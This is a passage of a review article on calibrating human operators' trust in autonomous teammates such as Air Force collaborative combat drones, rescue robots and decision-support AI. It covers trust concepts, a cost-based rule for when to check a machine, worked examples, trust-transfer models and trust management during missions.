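# Matching operators' trust in autonomous teammates to role, context and uncertainty

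## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Human-autonomy teaming is the study of people working with machines that choose some of their own actions, such as uncrewed aircraft, rescue robots and software agents. Much of the research concerns when a person should let the machine act, check its work or take over. Researchers in the field argue that this decision should depend on the task, the machine's role in it, the conditions, and how much anyone knows about what the machine will do.

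Suppose a fighter pilot has ordered four uncrewed jets to patrol a block of airspace, and one has just turned in an unexpected direction. The turn may be a fault that puts the jet in another aircraft's path, or a better way of covering the area than the pilot had in mind. The pilot can let the jet carry on, spend some seconds looking at the data behind the turn, or override it with a fixed heading. Meanwhile, the other three jets and the pilot's own aircraft also need attention.

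The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) for this kind of work. These are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and take orders from the fighters' pilots, and the service wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a single CCA high-level directives in the air, which its onboard software interpreted and carried out. Researchers study larger formations in simulators. For *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, each in charge of four CCAs.

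A real case like the odd turn occurred on the first live flight of the CCA programme's shared autonomy software, which Major Greg Search (2026) supervised as a test pilot and describes in *A Rulebook for Surprises*. The software had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside an area on a map and choose which way to turn. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, and he commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand, to lower the risk of further surprises and a collision. He also gives an example of surprising behaviour that makes sense. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, the software may cut across the corner to cover more ground, where a human pilot would follow the new boundary. He writes that operators have no guidance for judging whether a surprising machine is "smart or broken".

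The pilot in this example is the operator, the person who directs or supervises the machine during the work. (AI companies also use "operator" for a business that deploys a model.) The jets are autonomous teammates, machines that pursue a shared goal with a person and choose some of their own actions. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, set a stricter standard for a team, in which the human and the machine must depend on each other, bring complementary abilities, and respond to each other's input over more than a single exchange. Whether any current machine should be called a teammate is disputed.

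### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to failure. A pilot who could predict an autonomous jet's every turn would not need to trust it, and neither would a pilot who lost nothing if it went astray. Trust also has to concern one of the pilot's own goals, so the question of trust does not arise with a machine the pilot does not depend on.

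In 1995 the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it closer to an intention, and some writers treat it as a behaviour. Lee and See prefer "attitude" because they draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Someone who equates trust with behaviour will mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust.

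Reliance is the behaviour at the end of that chain, when an operator lets a machine act, or accepts its output, without checking. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, and others who find engaging it more trouble than it is worth. Conversely, a pilot who distrusts the turning jet may still leave it alone because something more urgent has come up.

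Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually performs the task and respects the relevant limits under given conditions. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) shows how far trust and trustworthiness can diverge in a simulation. Simulated people and robots worked together under rules for how each success or failure changes a person's trust. The scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust score, 73.2, although only 33.4% of its tasks succeeded. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust score, 38.2. No real people took part, and the rules include ways for trust to recover after a failure, so the result is evidence of what such rules can produce and doesn't estimate how often real operators misplace their trust in this way. Because trust and trustworthiness can diverge, researchers measure the gap between them as well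 as the amount of trust.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See name calibration as one of three qualities of well-placed trust. It is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. On a graph of trust against the machine's capability, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust lies above it, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, lies below it.

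Overtrust leads to misuse, which is relying on a machine when its performance doesn't justify it. Lee and See give two examples. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, which is rejecting a machine that would have done the job. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The terms misuse and disuse come from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. Lee and See admit that the distinction is a simplification, since people often rely on a machine only partly or temporarily.

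Because too much and too little trust both do damage, the aim is accurate trust, which may mean less of it. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for this aim over efforts that only try to raise people's trust in technology. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter account, in which trust is appropriate only when the machine's trustworthiness causes it. By that test, a pilot who trusts every aircraft equally and happens to be right about one of them does not have appropriate trust, because the pilot would trust that aircraft just as much if a software change made it less reliable.

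Resolution describes how finely trust tracks differences in capability. An operator has poor resolution if a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust. If the jets in a fleet vary widely but are of middling quality overall, such an operator can have the right average level of trust and still trust nearly every jet too much or too little.

Specificity is how much a person's trust varies between parts of a machine, which Lee and See call functional specificity, and from one moment to another, which they call temporal specificity. With high functional specificity, the pilot might trust a jet to hold its place in formation but doubt it at the edge of a patrol area. With high temporal specificity, the pilot would trust the jet less while an enemy was jamming its sensors and more once the jamming stopped. With low functional specificity, the pilot trusts or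 distrusts the system as a whole, so one jet's odd turn can make the pilot lose confidence in the other three.

However, Lee and See observe that high specificity may require separate information about each level of the automation, from the whole system down to a single mode. A pilot watching four jets has little time to read it. They also warn that information alone is not enough to produce appropriate trust, because people take it in partly through analogy and feeling.

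In their account, the information that supports trust falls into three groups. Performance is what the machine does and has done. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. The pilot judging the turn could consider the jet's record on earlier patrols, how its software picks a direction, or whether its designers intended it for airspace of this shape. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile, and operators often have only a record of good performance.

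Operators also differ in how much they trust automation before they start work. McGrath and colleagues describe Hoff and Bashir's model, which separates a person's general tendency to trust automation from trust that depends on the situation (workload, risk, mood) and trust learned by watching the system perform. People with a strong general tendency to trust are not necessarily careless. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust their trust more readily, but say this explanation needs testing.

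All of these concepts are hard to measure. Researchers can ask operators how much they trust a machine, record physiological signals, or count how often operators accept its output. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that experimenters measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, by varying how good the machine is and watching how much people follow it, even though the concepts differ. A survey of the signals by which machines can reassure people, *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), proposes calibrating people's behaviour rather than their attitude. In one study it covers, feedback on performance raised the trust people reported without a matching change in their behaviour towards the system.

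The proposal has merit because the pilot's safety in the next ten seconds depends on the pilot's behaviour. The pilot's attitude still matters because it affects what the pilot will do in a situation that no one has rehearsed. An experiment that records only acceptance cannot distinguish a pilot who trusts the jet from one who is too busy to check it.

### Performance trust and moral trust

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how people use words connected with trust and found that these words refer to more than competence. Their questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, groups 16 items under four headings, listed in the HRI Scale Database's entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). Performance trust consists of "reliable", with words such as predictable and consistent, and "capable", with skilled and competent. Moral trust consists of "sincere",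 with words such as candid and genuine, and "ethical", with principled and having integrity. Malle and Ullman have since moved to a version with five dimensions and say that the measure needs further validation (*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, 2023).

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies this distinction to weapons. One targeting system may capably and reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without accounting for nearby civilians. A second may strike less often because its safeguards hold it back when the expected harm to civilians is high. Measured by strikes alone, the second system is less reliable, but it may be more ethical. Wood concludes that it is a mistake to ask which system is more trustworthy, as if trustworthiness could be measured on a single scale.

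Wood then compares how two groups might view the same purely offensive, highly lethal drone. A humanitarian peacekeeping force may find it deeply untrustworthy because it is unlikely to help with the force's mission. A regular army unit fighting a comparable enemy may find it highly trustworthy because it kills reliably. He traces the difference in trust to the mission.

The peacekeepers may simply have no use for the drone, rather than distrust it. Lee and See's definition partly supports this reading, since trust applies only when a person depends on the machine. But if a headquarters assigned the drone to the peacekeepers as an escort, they would depend on it, and their doubts would then be a matter of trust in the full sense. The example also fits the earlier definition of trustworthiness, which ties it to a task, limits and conditions.

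Wood concedes that moral words don't fit machines well. Lee and See replace the question of whether a human partner means well with the question of what a machine's designers intended. Wood similarly applies sincerity to the people who deploy a system, saying that safeguards can show that they sincerely respect the laws of war. For an operator, moral trust in practice means expecting the machine to stay within limits that matter, even when crossing them would get the task done faster.

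### When to check: the reliance rule

An operator who knows how trustworthy a machine is still has to decide whether to check it. A comparison of expected costs gives a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is right in the case at hand, *c* the cost of a check, and *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches. If the operator does not check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If the operator does check, the cost is *c*, assuming that the check finds every error in time to prevent the harm. Leaving the machine unchecked is therefore the better choice when

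(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, that is, when *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

The threshold for reliance, 1 − *c*/*L*, rises as errors become more serious (larger *L*) and falls as checks become more burdensome (larger *c*). When *c* exceeds *L*, the threshold is below zero and no check is worthwhile. Being "right" has to include staying within the relevant limits. Otherwise a targeting system that always hits a vehicle, regardless of who is standing beside it, would have *p* = 1.

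Under this rule, an error in the operator's estimate of *p*, however large, leads to a wrong decision only if the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of the threshold. Misuse occurs when the estimate is above the threshold and the true value is below it, and disuse is the reverse. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold, and an experiment that finds miscalibrated trust does not by itself show that anyone made a worse decision.

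In the cockpit, *c* is mainly attention. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports a warning from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, that "a massive cognitive load" is already overwhelming operators in real time. Search describes a fighter pilot flying at full speed to intercept an enemy, who may be able to send an uncrewed jet one command every five minutes. At such a moment *c* is highest, and an uncaught error may also do the most harm.

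A pilot who applied the rule mechanically could then leave an unreliable-seeming machine unchecked because checking it would be disastrous. That would not justify having sent the machine. The rule compares only two options, and a commander has others, such as giving the machine a narrower task or not deploying it.

Real checks also miss some errors. If a check catches only a fraction *d* of errors, it prevents an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*dL*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *c*/(*dL*). A cursory look at a screen may therefore not be worthwhile even when a thorough inspection would be.

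### Role, context and uncertainty

The quantities in the rule can vary even for the same machine. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military AI, describes appropriate trust as dependent on the machine's capabilities and the context of the task. Three terms identify what these quantities depend on.

A machine's role is its function and its authority, meaning what it is there to do and what it may do without asking. Search expects that an autonomous agent may one day control a CCA from engine start to the return home, except for choosing targets and releasing weapons. Excluding those two tasks from the agent's role prevents it from making the gravest errors and so limits *L*, whatever the quality of the software.

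Context is the conditions and stakes under which the machine acts, and it can change all three quantities. In Search's test flight, an expert on the software was always on call, which made checks easy, but he notes that this will not be the case in combat. Some conditions that change *p* would not seem important to a human pilot. Search writes that an agent trained on ground-attack missions in a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a different mission in a rectangle than to the same mission in an area of another shape.

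One part of uncertainty is what the machine does not know about the case in front of it, such as whether a radar signal comes from a missile battery or a decoy. A machine can report this through a confidence display, which is a number, signal or sentence that indicates how sure it is. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, each possible target had a score from 0 to 100%, and the rules of the exercise treated a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also check the score against data from individual jets. The experimenters made some scores misleading, and in those cases a high score was a poor guide to the true probability.

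The other part is what the operator does not know about the machine. Search writes that much of this depends on how well the training covers live conditions, including the quality of the sensor data, and that even a perfectly trained agent would fail if its latest software update contained a bug. This ignorance is hard to remove when the stakes are high. If an uncaught error is a thousand times as bad as having to make a check, the threshold is 0.999. To be 95% confident that a machine exceeds it, a tester needs about 3,000 independent, error-free trials in mission-like conditions, and a software update can cast doubt on whether the results still apply.

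There are four competing but partly overlapping views on how operators and their organisations should manage trust in autonomous machines. The first is that people should decide how far to trust a machine task by task, according to its role and the situation. The second is to design machines and displays that correct an operator's trust as it drifts. The third is that people should settle what kind of relationship they have with the machine before deciding how much to trust it. Supporters of this view disagree over whether the machine is a teammate, a tool or, as Wood proposes, something like a working animal with a handler. The fourth is to procure systems built from components that different suppliers can replace, so that no one has to place all their trust in a single provider.

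## The case for matching trust to task, role and situation

Hoff and Bashir's model divides trust into dispositional, situational and learned trust, and a person who reports trusting a machine may be describing all three. A supervisor might report high trust in a robot because they like gadgets (dispositional), are short of staff (situational) and have watched the robot do well on easy jobs (learned). Only the last of these reasons is evidence about the robot, and it covers only easy jobs.

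Researchers who argue for matching trust to the task conclude that "do you trust it?" can't usefully be answered without specifying a task and a situation. Even an operator who knows a machine's average performance exactly can use it badly, because the average covers jobs that call for different decisions.

### A worked example

Suppose a software agent identifies vessels for a coastguard operator and handles 100 of them in a shift. Eighty are large ships in clear weather (type A), and the agent identifies 98% of these correctly. Twenty are small boats in heavy seas (type B), and it identifies 55% of these correctly. On average, it correctly identifies 78.4 ships and 11 boats, or 89.4% of all vessels. Suppose also that each check counts as a loss of 1 unit and each uncaught error as a loss of 10 units, and, for now, that a check catches every error.

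Checking everything costs 100. Relying on the agent for everything leaves 10.6 errors on average, which cost 106. Relying on it for ships and checking the boats costs 36, of which 16 is for uncaught errors about ships and 20 is for the checks.

With these costs, the reliance rule sets a 90% threshold for leaving the agent unchecked. The agent is above the threshold for ships and far below it for boats. Its average is just below the threshold, so an operator who knew only the average would check everything, at a cost of 100 units. That operator's trust would match the agent's overall performance perfectly, but its lack of specificity would add 64 units to the cost of each shift.

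The average can also change while the agent stays the same. If half the vessels were small boats, the overall figure would fall to 76.5%, and an operator who judged the agent as a whole would think it had got worse.

Telling the two types apart also takes effort, which is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.64 units per vessel. An operator who mistakes a ship for a boat spends 1 unit on a check when the expected loss without it was only 0.2. Mistaking a boat for a ship is worse, because the operator saves 1 unit by skipping the check but takes on an expected loss of 4.5. Operators should therefore treat vessels they are unsure about as boats.

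Now suppose that an uncaught error costs 100, because one of the vessels is sinking and the coastguard has to find it. The threshold rises to 99%, so the agent's 98% accuracy on ships is no longer enough. Relying on it for ships and checking the boats would cost 180, while checking everything would still cost 100. The operator should now check every identification, even though the agent's accuracy has not changed.

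People check an autonomous teammate's work more when they have more to lose, though not always for good reason. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) reports an experiment in which 30 participants defended a no-fly zone in a seven-minute simulation. Each controlled four uncrewed aircraft, and an autonomous teammate controlled four more in an adjoining area. Everyone began with $50, and participants who scored below a set mark lost $10 in one group and $40 in the other. The group with more at risk intervened more often in the teammate's area and let fewer enemies through, but its scores were not significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on a machine when the stakes are high, and so give themselves needless work.

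The scoring rules partly support Shaw's conclusion. For the more valuable type of enemy, a participant gained 50 points if the teammate destroyed it in the teammate's own area, gained 30 for stepping in and destroying it there, and lost 30 if it got through. If stepping in always worked, staying out was better only when the teammate stopped more than 75% of these enemies. The same 75% applied to the less valuable type (25, 15 and a loss of 15). The larger sum of money did not change the threshold, since the best way to reach the set mark was the same in both groups. However, participants with $40 at risk also had more reason to spend effort, and the teammate let more enemies through than the participants did, so some of the extra interventions were probably right.

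So far the coastguard's agent has only advised, and the operator has seen each identification before anyone acted on it. Suppose the agent becomes an executor and sends out a patrol boat or lets the vessel pass itself, while the operator watches. It identifies vessels as accurately as before, but the operator has to notice an error before the agent acts on it. If the operator catches only 40% of errors in time, the expected costs change as follows.

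| Policy | Adviser, error costs 10 | Adviser, error costs 100 | Executor, error costs 10 | Executor, error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100 | 100 | 163.6 | 736 |
| Rely on everything | 106 | 1,060 | 106 | 1,060 |
| Rely on ships, check boats | 36 | 180 | 90 | 720 |

When an error carries a loss of 10, the best policy is the same in both roles, but it results in a loss of 90 with an executor and 36 with an adviser. When an error carries a loss of 100, the best policy with an executor is to stop checking ships, which was the wrong policy with an adviser. This is because the checks have become too weak to be worth making on ships, not because the agent has become more trustworthy.

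A commander who compared 720 with 100 would keep the agent as an adviser while errors were that serious. When each error carries a loss of 10, the commander could let the agent act on ships and only advise on boats, which brings the loss back to 36. Choosing the agent's role in each task can therefore reduce losses more than any amount of monitoring afterwards.

### How trust carries from one task to another

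Operators have usually seen a machine do only some types of job and must guess how well it will do the rest. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how people make that guess. Their 32 participants watched a real robot do household jobs and a simulated car drive and park in virtual reality. In each setting, a participant saw either two successes or two failures on similar tasks. Before and after watching, participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted the machine to do three other tasks.

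Trust carried over mainly to similar tasks. In the household setting, participants' trust in the task they had watched differed from their trust in another task by 0.28 points when both were in the same category and by 1.78 points when they were not. Success also carried over more readily to easier tasks. In the driving setting, the gap was 1.25 points when participants had watched a hard task and rated an easier one, and 2.43 points when they had watched an easier task and rated a hard one. Failure seemed to carry over more to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant.

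Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Their answers correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks that matched the observed ones in category and difficulty, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in tasks of another category. Answers to a general question about trust therefore reflect trust in the kind of task the person has just seen. The participants saw only two demonstrations in each setting and had nothing at stake, so the figures may differ for operators with months of experience.

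Soh and colleagues then built models in which trust depends on the task. Each model places tasks in a space according to the words that describe them, and a success or failure on one task changes the predicted trust in nearby tasks. For household tasks and people the models had not seen before, the best version's predictions differed from reported trust by an average of 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, a modest improvement over the 0.182 for a model with a single trust value for all tasks.

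The models are also limited by how well they measure similarity between tasks. After the robot had steered round obstacles and failed to pick up a lemon, one model sensibly predicted trust of 0.86 that the robot could go to the table and 0.61 that it could pick up a banana. But the model also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon", which the robot could not do.

*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) scores each task from 0 to 1 on every capability it needs, such as sensing or processing, instead of relying on similarity of wording. The machine also has a level of each capability, which the operator does not know. Trust is the probability that the machine will succeed at the task, given what the operator believes about those levels.

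The belief about each capability is a range, from a lower limit *a* to an upper limit *b*, within which every level is equally likely. At the start *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A success on a task that requires a level inside the range raises *a* to that level, and a failure lowers *b* to it. In the simplest version, a machine always succeeds if its level is at least what the task requires. Trust in a task that requires level *r* is then 1 if *r* is below *a*, 0 if *r* is above *b*, and in between

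trust = (*b* − *r*)/(*b* − *a*).

If a drone succeeds at a task that requires a capability of 0.6 and fails at one that requires 0.8, trust is 1 for a task that requires 0.5, one half for a task that requires 0.7, and 0 for one that requires 0.9. If the drone later succeeds at the 0.9 task, the range widens from 0.6–0.8 to 0.6–0.9, and trust in the 0.7 task rises to two thirds. When a task needs several capabilities, the model multiplies the trust values for each. To describe people, who are less strict, it replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve, so that trust falls gradually as the requirement rises past the machine's estimated capability.

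The updating rule can lower trust in a capability that didn't cause the failure. Suppose all we know about the drone is that it failed a task requiring 0.8 in sensing and 0.3 in processing. The rule lowers the upper limit for both capabilities, so in the simplest version trust falls to 0 for every task that requires more than 0.3 in processing, even if a bad sensor caused the failure. For machines that keep long records, the researchers offer an alternative that fits the limits to the whole history of successes and failures.

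Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the model on 284 online participants, who first rated how much sensing and processing each of four driving tasks required. The participants then watched videos of a simulated self-driving car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and said how much they trusted it to do the fourth. The model's predictions were off by 0.196 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of the word-based model was off by 0.220, and a model with one trust value for all tasks by 0.280. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings of task requirements are subjective. An operator who misjudges how much a task demands will put the wrong number into the formula.

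These tests measure how well a model predicts the trust that people report, which may be misplaced. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) try to determine which opinion people ought to follow in each case. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns which to choose by playing. In a contextual bandit, the player also sees information before each round that affects which choice is best.

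Their indicator starts with the features of the case, the human's opinion, the AI's opinion and the decision they are about to make together. The algorithm estimates the reward for each possible answer and selects the one with the highest score. One version, LinUCB, calculates the estimate as a weighted sum of the features and adds a bonus for answers it has little experience with. The indicator then marks each opinion that matches the selected answer as one to trust, and the others as ones to distrust. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm updates its estimates.

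Henrique and Santos replayed three sets of data from earlier experiments. In one, 1,169 people predicted whether a person on a speed date would want to see their partner again. Over the 2,400 trials in which people and the AI agreed most, the AI alone was right 1,680 times, people who had seen its advice 1,537 times, and the LinUCB indicator about 2,263 times. In another, 1,096 people estimated the risk that released defendants would break their terms of release. The best version of the indicator scored 744,700 points out of a possible 1.1 million, compared with 635,340 for people with AI advice.

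The third set came from 21 endoscopists, who diagnosed bowel lesions from 504 videos and gained or lost a point for each diagnosis. They scored 5,229 unaided and 5,979 with the AI's advice, while the AI alone scored 6,303. The best version of the indicator scored about 7,858 out of a possible 8,619. Henrique and Santos report an overall gain of 10 to 38%, which is roughly the indicator's margin over the AI alone, but its margin over people's final decisions was about 50% in the speed-dating data.

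There are several reasons to expect less in practice. A different algorithm won on each dataset, and one of the others did worse than the unaided endoscopists, so someone must choose the right algorithm in advance. The endoscopists' data contain 8,619 trials but only 504 lesions, so each lesion appears about 17 times, and an algorithm that learns the outcome after each trial may come to recognise some of them. Real cases seldom repeat like this. The method also assumes prompt and accurate feedback. An operator who overrides a drone's turn may never get it, because no one sees what the drone would have done. Nobody has yet tried the indicator with people making live decisions, who would have to decide how far to trust it.

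Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration as the reward lost by not always following the best opinion. On this measure, a team is badly calibrated if both the human and the machine are ignorant. Under the usual definition, an operator who places 55% trust in a machine that is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though the operator is still often wrong.

### An agent manual for combat aircraft

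Search, the CCA test pilot, wants to put this kind of reasoning into an Air Force manual. Existing manuals are written for particular aircraft, on the assumption that unexpected behaviour is a fault. His "agent manual" would cover the job of supervising agents and apply to every aircraft with similar software. The Air Force already has job-based manuals for flight testing and for evacuating patients by air. If an agent began to cut corners on patrol, the service could then judge the behaviour once and send its judgement to every fleet, without amending each aircraft's manual.

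The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent. A pilot with 20 years of close air support in the F-16 might struggle with the stealth missions of the B-2 bomber, but to an agent these missions are only inputs and outputs. The manual would therefore list tasks such as staying inside a boundary or timing the release of a weapon. Supervisors would compare the inputs they expected that day with those the agent had trained on.

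Search would express the risk as a probability. Simulators would produce a heatmap of the agent's reliability across tasks, and operators would then allow for differences between sensor data in training and in live missions. He admits that combining all this into probabilities "will not be easy".

The rating would also depend on the operator's spare attention. According to Search, he can fly one drone if he has to land it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. The manual would rate a task as more difficult when it was likely to need more commands than the operator could give.

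The heatmap would supply the probability in the reliance rule, but Search seems to treat attention in the opposite way. The rule has a busy operator check less, while the manual would call for more caution. Both can be right, because the manual would also help a commander decide whether to send the machine at all. The executor columns in the coastguard example support Search, because they show how much is lost in a role when the operator can't supervise it properly.

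Search thinks the people who fight should define what is valuable, so he rejects having senior leaders tell units how to use the aircraft. He also thinks a manual that only told pilots to expect surprises would be too vague to help, and that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is too general to set limits for individual tasks. His case rests on flight-test experience, and no experiment has compared operators with and without the kind of manual he favors.

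### Decisions with no correct answer

In the coastguard example, someone can eventually establish whether the agent was right, but that is not possible for every decision. Two medics may each have good reasons for treating a different casualty first. In the Moment, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), studies whether people will delegate such decisions to AI. DARPA (2025) says it wants difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, not tasks with a clear right answer. The programme tests whether people delegate more readily to a decision-maker whose priorities match their own.

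*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes trials that Dstl ran with the programme's tools in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. Using scenarios on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality, researchers measured how each medic weighed factors such as whether a casualty was the attacker or the victim, whether they had a similar military background, and how long and how well they might live. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they would delegate to this "medic", and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The article gives no results.

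In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a study from the American side of the programme, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured the priorities of 64 US military medical personnel, then showed them decisions by an AI matched to those priorities, a mismatched AI and an AI with no adjustment. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22 when the AI was matched on one priority and 0.23 when it was matched on several. Alignment therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

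Yet when participants had to choose between the matched and the unadjusted AI, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. Because the choice was forced, a small but consistent preference could produce this result. The figure does not show how many participants would rather have kept the decision or given it to a human colleague. This matters because the programme's second phase aims at delegation with no human in the loop, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, a company that builds AI for the programme.

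In decisions like these, the probability that the machine is right has to be replaced by the probability that it decides as someone would want, which depends on whose wishes count. A medic who puts members of their own unit first may trust an AI that does the same, but casualties from other units have no reason to share that trust. If an army instead set the AI to follow an agreed standard, some medics would find its decisions less like their own and might trust it less, even though it was doing what the army intended.

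### Reliability in a situation nobody has tested

The main objection to matching trust to the task is that the operator needs to know how reliable the machine is in the case at hand, and nobody knows that in a new situation. The coastguard example assumed reliabilities of 98% and 55%, but a real operator would have only a few impressions to go on. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have done little work on how people judge a system's trustworthiness.

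A rough estimate is often enough, however, because it only has to fall on the right side of the threshold. When an error costs 10, an operator who thought the agent was right about 75% of boats would be 20 points too high but would still be right to check them. Rough estimates are less reliable when errors are grave. When an error costs 100, the threshold for ships is 99% and the agent is right about 98% of them, so an overestimate of slightly more than one point would lead the operator to wrongly skip the check.

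The operator can also begin by checking every job of a new kind and stop once the record is good enough. The operator needs 29 independent jobs without an error to be 95% confident that the agent is right more than 90% of the time, and 299 to be equally confident that it is right more than 99% of the time. But an agent that is right 98% of the time has only a 56% chance of getting through 29 jobs without an error, so the operator will often have to keep checking a good agent for longer.

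Dividing the work into more types leaves less evidence about each one. If an operator sorts 100 jobs into 20 types of five jobs each, and the agent gets all five jobs of one type right, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that it is right more than about 55% of the time on that type. Models of trust transfer reduce the problem by using evidence from similar tasks, but this is only safe if the tasks are similar in ways that affect the machine's performance. A change in the shape of a patrol area may affect performance more than a change of mission.

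An operator who trusts the machine equally on every task is still predicting how it will do in a new situation, by assuming that it will do as well as it has on average. Only an operator who checks everything, or a commander who does not deploy the machine, can do without an estimate. In the coastguard example, checking everything costs 100 whatever the agent's accuracy, which is reasonable for an operator with time to spare but impossible for a pilot in combat.

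The objection is harder to answer when the operator does not realise that the situation is new. Before a flight, supervisors can compare the expected conditions with those in training, as Search recommends, but only for conditions that someone thought to list. In flight, jamming may make a familiar task unfamiliar without changing the display, and the pilot will go on relying on a figure that no longer applies. Only information that arrives during the flight can then correct the pilot's trust.

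## The case for managing trust while the work goes on

An operator's trust can be right at take-off and wrong an hour later, because the machine has met conditions it wasn't trained for or because the operator has seen it fail once and given up on it. Supporters of managing trust during a mission accept that trust should depend on the task and the situation, but they argue that it will drift anyway, so a person or the machine itself has to track and correct it.

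### Enough trust for the task

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) develop this view for robots that search dangerous places alongside people. They aim for "satisficing" trust, meaning trust that is good enough for the task at hand. A rescuer might let a slow rover map an empty building by itself, but would need far more trust to let a drone fly unsupervised near civilians.

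When trust falls short of what a task needs, the team can try to raise it, or a person can take more control of the robot so that the task needs less trust. Webb and Hunt call the second option variable autonomy. They add that if the robot's abilities are becoming a poor match for the task, the team should lower the operator's trust.

Operators need time to take more control, so taking it back is hardest when they are busiest. In the coastguard example, keeping the agent as an adviser and checking all its work cut losses sharply when errors were serious, but a fighter pilot may have no time for such checks.

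Webb and Hunt divide trust management into three phases. Before a mission, team members answer a short questionnaire about how much they trust the robot. Trainers then explain how the robot makes decisions and where it is likely to fail. The team also writes a concept of operations, which sets out how much the robot may do alone in each kind of situation, what would change that, and who is responsible for the result. For example, it might require a robot watching a building to refer the decision to a person if a civilian needs help to get out.

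During the mission, software estimates each person's trust from signs such as how often they override the robot, how they move around it and where they look. Webb and Hunt rule out questionnaires at this stage because people would not welcome them in a dangerous place. The software feeds the signs into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which each piece of evidence shifts the estimate of something nobody can observe directly. Each robot would keep one network for how far to trust its teammates and another for how far they trust it. If someone's trust is too low for the next task, or is falling towards that level, the robot might explain itself or hand over control, or a commander might step in.

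After the mission, the team compares the estimates with the logs and interviews, and adjusts the weight it gives to each sign. Analysts also simulate what would have happened if the robot or the people had acted differently.

This loop measures the operator's trust, but calibration also depends on how trustworthy the machine is. If an enemy jams a jet and the display doesn't change, the pilot's behaviour won't reveal the problem. The loop helps only if another source, such as a second aircraft, shows that conditions have changed. Webb and Hunt expect awareness of such changes to be decisive in any attempt to lower trust, but most of their detailed proposals are about measuring the operator.

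### Teams formed on the spot

A team that has just met can do little of the preparation. Rescuers at a disaster may have to work with a robot they have never seen, and must start with swift trust. *Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming* (Haring, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the trust that members of a temporary group need when they have no shared history by which to judge each other and little prospect of working together again.

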